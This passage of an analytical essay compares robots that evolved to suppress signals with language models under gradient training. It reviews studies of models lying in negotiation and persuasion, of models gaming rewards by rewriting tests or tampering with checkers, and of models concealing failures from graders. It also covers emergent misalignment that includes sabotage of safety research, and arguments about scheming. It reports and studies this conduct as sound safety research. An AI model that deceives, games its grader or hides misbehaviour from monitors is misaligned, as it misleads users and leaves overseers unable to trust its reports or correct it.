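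Ying and colleagues found better evidence that the lies were not simple mistakes by asking the models to assess their own statements. Models without guidance identified every statement that the auditor had marked as deceptive. After guidance towards deception, Gemini identified only 67% and Qwen 70%. The models also gave excuses. Kimi described its misleading statements as "bluffing" and as normal in bargaining. These answers show that the models could recognise the falsehoods afterwards. They are weaker evidence about what produced the falsehoods, because a model can give a plausible reason for a statement without having used that reason to produce it.

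### Language models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people, who each chose the message they preferred.

The researchers trained the model with two methods. In the simpler one, rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the message that fewer audience members preferred and trained the model to make the winning message more likely. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what audience members had thought about both messages. Both methods adjusted the model's weights through gradient training, but the immediate objective was to imitate winning messages and, in text feedback, also to predict the audience's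 comments.

The researchers then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other messages for numbers that did not appear in the source. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Win rate against original model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
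| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source, and before training the checks flagged only a small share of their messages. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After text feedback, the model wrote that the case was made of soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. In another example, the source reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the post gave the number as 80.

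The abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales for Llama under rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama under text feedback. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method. They include a 188.6% rise in disinformation, but for Llama, disinformation on social media fell.

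Some of the increases are also too small to distinguish from noise in the checking. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 of the original Llama's sales pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of the pitches written after text feedback. The entire 14% rise comes from the first check.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, location and income instead of a short biography. Win rates rose again, but misconduct increased less consistently. Averaged over both models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%. Disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 5.7%. The clearest case of misrepresentation also came from this experiment. After text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 33, 36 and 41 of Llama's pitches in its three checks,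 up from 22, 24 and 29.

For the most part, the false claims cannot have helped the models win. With the first audience, misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would explain only 0.3 of the model's 5.9-point gain. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half under rejection fine-tuning, while its sales hardly changed. With the second audience, Qwen gained 7.8 points under text feedback, and its misrepresentation barely rose. The models evidently became more persuasive in other ways, and many of the new falsehoods may have been by-products of a more enthusiastic style.

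The same question arose about the robots that lit up away from the food. El and Zou could investigate it with their existing data by checking whether messages with a false claim beat honest messages about the same product more often than chance. They could also train a control model on randomly chosen messages, which would serve the same purpose as the blind robots in the Lausanne experiments. If the control model also invented more facts, the cause would be the fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's preferences.

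The checks are rough. The disinformation check detects only numbers that aren't in the source, so it misses false claims without numbers and flags true figures from elsewhere. The misrepresentation check tests whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct, which is an indirect way to measure whether the pitch matches the product description. Human raters still agreed with it on 18 of 20 pitches.

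El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the Llama trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the result with the simulated audience. The significance test treats the choices as independent, although they came from the same 38 people judging 49 pairs, so the reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the evidence. The test shows that the training made pitches more persuasive to people, but it does not show that people believed false ones.

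### Who could stop listening?

The experiments differ in what changed and in how honest the agents were to begin with:

| Study | Who competes | What changes | Honest at first? | Withheld or falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi | Beneficiary and donor | Table of action values | No, random | Neither, since a signal had nothing to reveal |
| Alon and colleagues | Buyer and seller | Nothing, the agents plan | Only the naive buyer | Both, depending on the seller |
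| *Emergent Communication under Competition* | Sender and receiver | Network weights | No, untrained | Less communicated as conflict grew |
| Blumenkamp and Prorok | One agent and its former team | One agent's weights | Yes | Falsified |
| Ying and colleagues | Two bidders | Written instructions | No | Falsified |
| El and Zou | Two message writers | Network weights | Mostly | Falsified, in a small share of messages |

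Falsehoods appeared where the receivers could not adapt. The grid team had frozen weights, and neither the client nor the simulated audiences learned from being misled. They also could not check claims. El and Zou point out that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. Where receivers could respond, by learning or by planning, senders mostly ended up revealing less. Six experiments with such different tasks can't establish a rule, but evolved agents showed the same pattern, with a fixed test or a slow-changing receiver being easier to exploit.

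The task also prevents competitors from staying silent, since a bidder or a seller's model has to write something, just as the mushroom eaters had to send a signal. But they can still leave things out, and the checks in both language-model experiments were designed to find false or improper statements, not omissions. For example, the junior developer could advertise its low price without mentioning that it needs 21 days. The auditor would have no false statement to count, even though the client might well assume that the shop would be ready in time.

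In one self-assessment, Qwen wrote that it had withheld the true value of an item. Researchers could measure withholding by asking the client after each bid how long the developer would take, then comparing the answers with the private profile. They could do this before and after the bidder revised its instructions. If the answers became less accurate while the number of false statements stayed the same, the bidder would be suppressing information much as the robots did.

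## Which findings should carry over to gradient training?

The Lausanne robots changed through mutation and selection, while almost all language models change through gradient training. A robot result is more likely to apply to these models if any method that favours higher scores would produce it than if it depended on selection itself.

### Selection moves the average uphill

When individuals differ only slightly, selection and gradient training do nearly the same thing. Harris derives the Price equation for biological populations before turning to AI systems. The equation splits the change in a trait's population average into two parts. The first is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. The second is the average change that mutation causes between parent and offspring.

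If relative fitness rises by b for each unit of the trait, the covariance is b times the trait's variance. Leaving mutation aside, this gives an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G × d(ln W̄)/dz̄

Here z̄ is the average trait, G its heritable variance and W̄ the average fitness. In an invented example, robots are lit at the food 50% of the time on average, with a heritable standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so G is 0.01. If a robot that is always lit there has a log fitness 0.2 lower than one that never is, the average share of time lit falls by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, per generation.

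Gradient training changes a weight by a learning rate times the slope of the objective. Lande's equation has the same form, with heritable variance in place of the learning rate. But a trainer sets the learning rate, whereas selection uses up variance unless mutation replaces it. The equation also fits the robots only loosely, because a single flipped bit could turn off a robot's light altogether.

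With several traits, G becomes a table of variances and covariances, and selection on one trait also changes other traits that share genes with it. In the robots, separate weights controlled the light and the tracks, which limited these side effects. A language model uses many of the same weights for very different tasks, so rewarding one behaviour can also change behaviours that the reward did not target.

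### Why the same incentive can look sudden

The resemblance between selection and gradient training weakens when a behaviour is rare. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the replicator equation, a standard model of selection, with the softmax policy gradient, a common way to train a network by reward. The replicator equation describes the share of a population that takes an action, while the policy gradient changes the probability that a single learner takes it. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this correspondence "population-policy equivalence".

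A softmax converts a score for each action into a probability. If there are two actions and one earns 1 more than the other, the better action's share p grows at these rates:

selection: p(1 − p)

softmax policy gradient: 2p²(1 − p)²

When an action's frequency p is small, selection increases p at a rate proportional to p, but the policy gradient increases it at a rate proportional only to p². Slightly raising the score of an action that a learner takes 1% of the time would add little to its average reward, so the gradient on that score is small.

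Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for language models, partly corrects this. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. With large groups, and ignoring the method's limit on the size of each update, the rate becomes 2(p(1 − p))^(3/2). The time each method needs is as follows:

| Share of the better action | Selection | Policy gradient | GRPO |
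|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 47 | 7 |
| From 10% to 50% | 2.2 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 4.6 | 54 | 10 |

The total times matter less than how they are divided, because a trainer could shorten them by raising the learning rate. The better action's share stays below 10% for about half the run under selection and for nearly nine-tenths of it under the policy gradient. Halfway through, its share is only about 2% under the policy gradient, compared with 9% under selection. Someone who checked a policy-gradient run occasionally would see almost no change for most of it and then a rapid takeover, although the incentive never changed.

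The delay can be much worse when there are more than two actions. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, show that a softmax policy gradient can be exponentially slow to leave an inferior action that it already chooses almost every time. Penalising even worse actions makes this inferior action more likely, which can at first lower the best action's probability.

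Slow recovery also matters when an opponent changes. Hennes and colleagues describe a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the policy-gradient learner hardly ever plays tails, so it adapts slowly. Gradient-trained rivals that had stopped responding to lights might likewise be slow to start again if the lights became informative.

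### Tuning language models by evolution

Researchers can now test how much the method matters in language models themselves. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned models with up to 8 billion weights without calculating gradients. At each step, they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then updated the original weights θ by

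θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

where N is 30, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, Zₙ is how far that copy's score was above or below average in standard deviations, and α is the learning rate. Noise that raised the score therefore counts in favour of a change, and noise that lowered it counts against.

This method differs from the Lausanne method more than the name "evolution strategies" suggests. The next model comes from a weighted average of all 30 random changes to the weights, so no copy survives to reproduce. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains that the procedure uses these changes to approximate a gradient. It therefore tests whether calculating the gradient exactly makes a difference, not what selection among separate lineages would do.

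Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, while GRPO reached 32.5%. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this advantage in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. GRPO did better in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by a few points, but by 37.6% to 15.2% for a small Llama model on Countdown.

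It is also unclear how far the method scales. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the method's direct form becomes ineffective and unstable in large language models, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining, unlike fine-tuning, needs large populations.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with gradient training by using each to train a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in succession. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far from their starting values as gradient training did, and in a nearly unrelated direction.

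Most of that movement was random drift. In directions that do not affect the score, the noise never averages out completely, and the expected distance after T steps is

√(α²dT/N)

where d is the number of weights. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, the formula gives about 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.28. Neutral mutations accumulate in animal populations in much the same way. Here, drift had side effects. After all four tasks, accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies, while under GRPO it had risen slightly to 78.3%.

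Hoy and colleagues also tested models whose weights lay partway between the two solutions. Accuracy never dropped sharply between the two, so there was no equivalent of the fitness valley between the robots' food and poison codes. A model with billions of weights may have many more ways around such valleys. But both solutions started from the same pretrained model, and neither depended on a partner interpreting a signal correctly.

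The training method did seem to affect reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, training with GRPO, a gradient-based method, sometimes led it to answer with a few nonsensical symbols instead of words, unless a sufficiently strong penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Training with evolution strategies produced no such answers, even without a penalty.

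Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies resist reward hacking because they reward the average performance of many slightly altered models, so an exploit that works only with very precise weights would score badly. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". Under a formula Harris gives, mutations a tenth as large as the width of a fitness peak, acting on 33 traits, reduce a population's growth rate to 19% of what the peak would otherwise allow. On a peak ten times as wide, the figure is 85%, so the wider peak would win even if it were only a quarter as high.

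That would not protect against an exploit that still works after small changes to the weights. A robot with a strongly negative weight between its food sensor and its light stays dark at the food even if the weight shifts a little. The evidence is also limited to one model and one task, with four runs per setting.

### What differs besides the method

Language models also differ from the robots in ways that have little to do with how the weights change:

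| | Lausanne robots | Language models in gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population of 1,000 | Usually one model |
| Source of new behaviour | Random bit flips | Calculated changes to the weights |
| Number of weights | 33 | Often billions |
| Behaviour at the start | Random | Learned from human text |
| Who responds | Rivals that also evolve | A trainer and automatic graders |

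A population can contain dark and bright robots at once, whereas a single model can only vary its behavior between attempts. The starting point probably matters more than this difference. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a version of the Countdown puzzle in which they could either solve the problem or tamper with the files that defined and checked it. Of eight ordinary models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it does, only two learned to cheat.

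The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 190 of which cheated. When reinforcement learning began, the models still almost never cheated, but most learned to cheat within 100 steps. Two reached cheating rates of 80–90%, while Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat. The examples also affected how models cheated. One fine-tuned model nearly always rewrote the checker, as some of the examples did, while a model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number.

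*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides another sign that the starting point matters. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning on a narrow task predicted how badly it would answer particular unrelated questions afterwards. Unlike the robots, which began with random weights, a pretrained model may already have learned that graders exist and how people cheat them.

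Unlike rival robots, trainers can also change what earns points. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it was fixing or removing training environments that rewarded misbehaviour. It thought earlier changes of this kind probably explained an improvement in a newer model. However, trainers can only correct behaviour that someone has detected, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

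### Do costly leaks disappear?

The best-supported robot finding is that selection suppresses information that lowers a robot's score when others receive it. Gradient training should do the same, because it reduces the probability of any behaviour that reliably lowers the reward. This requires only that the model vary in how much it reveals and receive less reward when it reveals more, so the model doesn't need a concept of secrecy.

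If the grader rewards apparent success, an admission of failure is such a leak. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described graders who rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other reversed these preferences.

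In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The documents had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model's honesty depend more on whether honesty seemed to earn reward.

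This supports the prediction only indirectly, because the researchers changed what the documents said about rewards and did not watch training remove a particular disclosure. A closer match to the comparison between sighted and blind robots would be to train two copies of a model, both of which write progress reports, and have the grader read only one copy's reports. If only that copy stopped reporting its failures, the grader's access to the reports would be the cause.

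Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) suggests that training environments may already work this way, and that models may try to look successful because some environments reward them for it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) points out that penalties for whatever a monitor detects can have a similar effect, since a model may learn to conceal misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

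### Does suppression weaken as it succeeds?

Suppression probably weakened among the robots because rivals stopped paying much attention to lights. A fixed grader, like the fixed test in Avida, does not adapt in this way. If it subtracts a point for admitting a failure, the penalty stays the same however rare admissions become.

Policy gradients nevertheless produce a similar slowdown for a different reason. In the two-action example, a behaviour whose reward is 1 lower than the alternative's takes 2.3 time units to fall from 1% to 0.1% under selection. It takes about 22 under GRPO and about 452 under the softmax policy gradient. With the softmax policy gradient, the rate of decline depends on the square of the behaviour's share, which was also an assumption of the simplified model of the robots' feedback.

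The light the robots still emitted did them little harm, but a rare behaviour in a language model can do as much damage as ever when it appears. Such behaviour fades slowly because it seldom occurs during training.

A suppressed behaviour can also come back. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models trained on programming problems whose tests they could rewrite. At first they often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions usually failed the new ones, so they earned little reward. They then turned to solving the problems properly. When that stopped raising their reward, they went back to rewriting tests, this time with a strategy that worked.

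The failed attempts resemble a fitness valley, since a badly rewritten test scored no better than an honest failure. The models may have crossed it partly through honest work. *From Rebound to Remedy* suggests that trying to solve the problems taught the models what a passing answer looked like. If training had removed test rewriting completely in the middle phase, the models would have had to discover it again. The results do not show how rare test rewriting became in a typical run or how long it could have stayed rare.

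### Gradual and abrupt misbehaviour

The robots could quickly evolve to stop emitting light because each small reduction seemed to increase their fitness. Gradient training depends even more on small changes that each help, since it follows the local slope and cannot try several large changes at once. In reinforcement learning, the model must also happen to cheat before training can reward it for cheating.

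Deng and colleagues recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which models could exploit flaws in programming tests. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts involved cheating. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach this point sooner, and the timing for a single model varied widely with the learning rate, the order of problems and the number of attempts per problem.

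Hacking began earlier when models made more attempts per problem. This may be because larger groups are more likely to include a cheating attempt. If a model cheats 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one that cheats, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Training on easy problems before hard ones also made hacking worse.

The timing was still fairly predictable. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks only how often a model answers correctly, cheats or does something else on each problem. In simplified form, each step multiplies these shares by factors that depend on recent results, then adds the effects of training on other problems. This is close to a model of selection with mutation. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, they predicted the typical onset for a 4-billion-weight model under eight new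 training set-ups with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each new set-up to estimate the onset in the other runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5%, because individual runs varied widely.

Hacking that seems to appear suddenly can thus follow a regular build-up. This is easier to see in the experiments where Khalifa and colleagues changed only the proportion of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data. Hacking took off later in all three models tested when the proportion was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. If hacking had depended on one unlikely leap, we would not expect a modest change in the starting behaviour to shift its timing so consistently.

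A harder case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other bad behaviour.

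*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both effects in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The instructions included hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their scores on evaluations of blackmail, framing a colleague and other misconduct rose along with cheating. The scores of models that never learned to cheat did not rise.

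This evidence suggests that the wider misconduct grew along with the narrow behaviour rather than in a separate jump afterwards. But the published curves average several runs, so, like the robot curves, they could hide sudden changes in individual runs.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the effect beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described hacking more favourably, but after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents (scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). This is a strong example of a side effect that one would not predict from the reward alone. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment.

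Other studies report sharper changes. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) calls phase transitions in this kind of fine-tuning "an established empirical phenomenon". It cites 2025 experiments in which the weights began changing in a different direction within a narrow range of training steps. It also cites an analysis by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour changed considerably later than the gradient peaked in size. An abrupt turn in the weights therefore need not mean an abrupt change in behaviour.

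Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found the pattern less reliable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became broadly misaligned. When they trained only a very small set of added weights, these changed direction sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but not in the later phases, even though the model's behaviour changed then too.

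The model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice. This effect largely disappeared once the researchers made the safe answers as long as the risky ones, so the rapid recovery may have come more from the answers' length than their safety.

The way misalignment is measured can also make a change look more abrupt than it is. Following earlier work, Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. If every answer slipped from 35 to 25 in alignment, the share of misaligned answers would jump from zero to 100%. Recording the scores themselves would help distinguish a steep decline from a slight one that crosses the threshold.

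### The dispute over evolution as an analogy

Much of the interest in evolved deception comes from a broader analogy between evolution and gradient training. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet many people use contraception and pursue aims that don't increase their number of descendants. Gradient training might similarly select for high reward and produce a model with different aims. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that such a model could behave well during training to avoid modification and pursue its own aims afterwards.

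In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith put the probability of this at roughly 25% for sufficiently capable, goal-directed models trained with standard methods. He was concerned partly because many different long-term goals would give a model reason to perform well in training, so training might produce one of them. But a schemer has to reason about training, which a model directly motivated to do the task could skip, and training might remove that extra reasoning.

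In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the analogy with human evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in an AI's abilities that would break the methods keeping it aligned. People who predict this jump point out that human abilities grew enormously in a period too short for much genetic change.

Pope attributes that jump to culture. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, and before culture nearly all of that learning was lost at death. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as through genes. AI developers do not run a billion steps of learning for each step of an outer process and then delete the results, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump.

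He makes a similar argument about human aims. Modern people learn from new experiences throughout their lives, and their brains were never trained in the ancestral environment. He therefore regards modern and ancestral people as separate training runs, not as one trained system behaving differently after deployment.

One reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, says this account is misleading about evolutionary history where it claims that the products of an animal's learning are lost when its generation dies. Many young songbirds, for example, learn their songs from adults, so social learning alone cannot explain why human abilities took off. If we are uncertain what caused that takeoff, it is harder to be sure that the same cause is absent from AI development.

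Pope's conclusion is also broader than his example supports, since explaining one jump does not make evolution irrelevant to every question about training. His underlying standard, that a result carries over only if both systems share the mechanism behind it, is still a good one.

By that standard, the robots are a better comparison for gradient training than humans are. Selection acted directly on the weights of their networks, and no robot learned anything during its life, so Pope's objection, which concerns learning inside an outer process, does not apply. Gradient training can also use a score that falls when information gets out, which is what led the robots to suppress it. But the robots don't support the argument about hidden aims, because selection changed what they did without giving them aims.

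### What scheming would require

Scheming requires at least two things that the robots' networks were too simple to support. A schemer must know that it is being trained or tested and that its behaviour there affects what happens to it later. It must also have goals that extend beyond training, because otherwise it has no reason to give up anything now to gain influence later.

Some language models now meet part of the first requirement. Højmark and colleagues describe a test in which a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Their measure of how strongly a model follows the grader's preferences also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after researchers trained an open model to hack rewards. Such a model acts on information about its grader, but it need not have any goals for what happens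 after it is scored.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) also looked for longer-term aims. At Anthropic, they trained a large model on 80 environments known to be hackable, all taken from real training runs. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks.

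The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no misbehaviour would have earned a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or pursuit of reward beyond the current task. In the 2025 Anthropic study, by contrast, models that had learned to cheat did sabotage safety research. The two studies used different models and training environments, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

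The negative result deserves limited weight, because a model with long-term aims would have reason to hide them in such tests. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that their model was misaligned, even though they had trained it to cheat. They think auditors will need other techniques, such as examining a model's internal workings.
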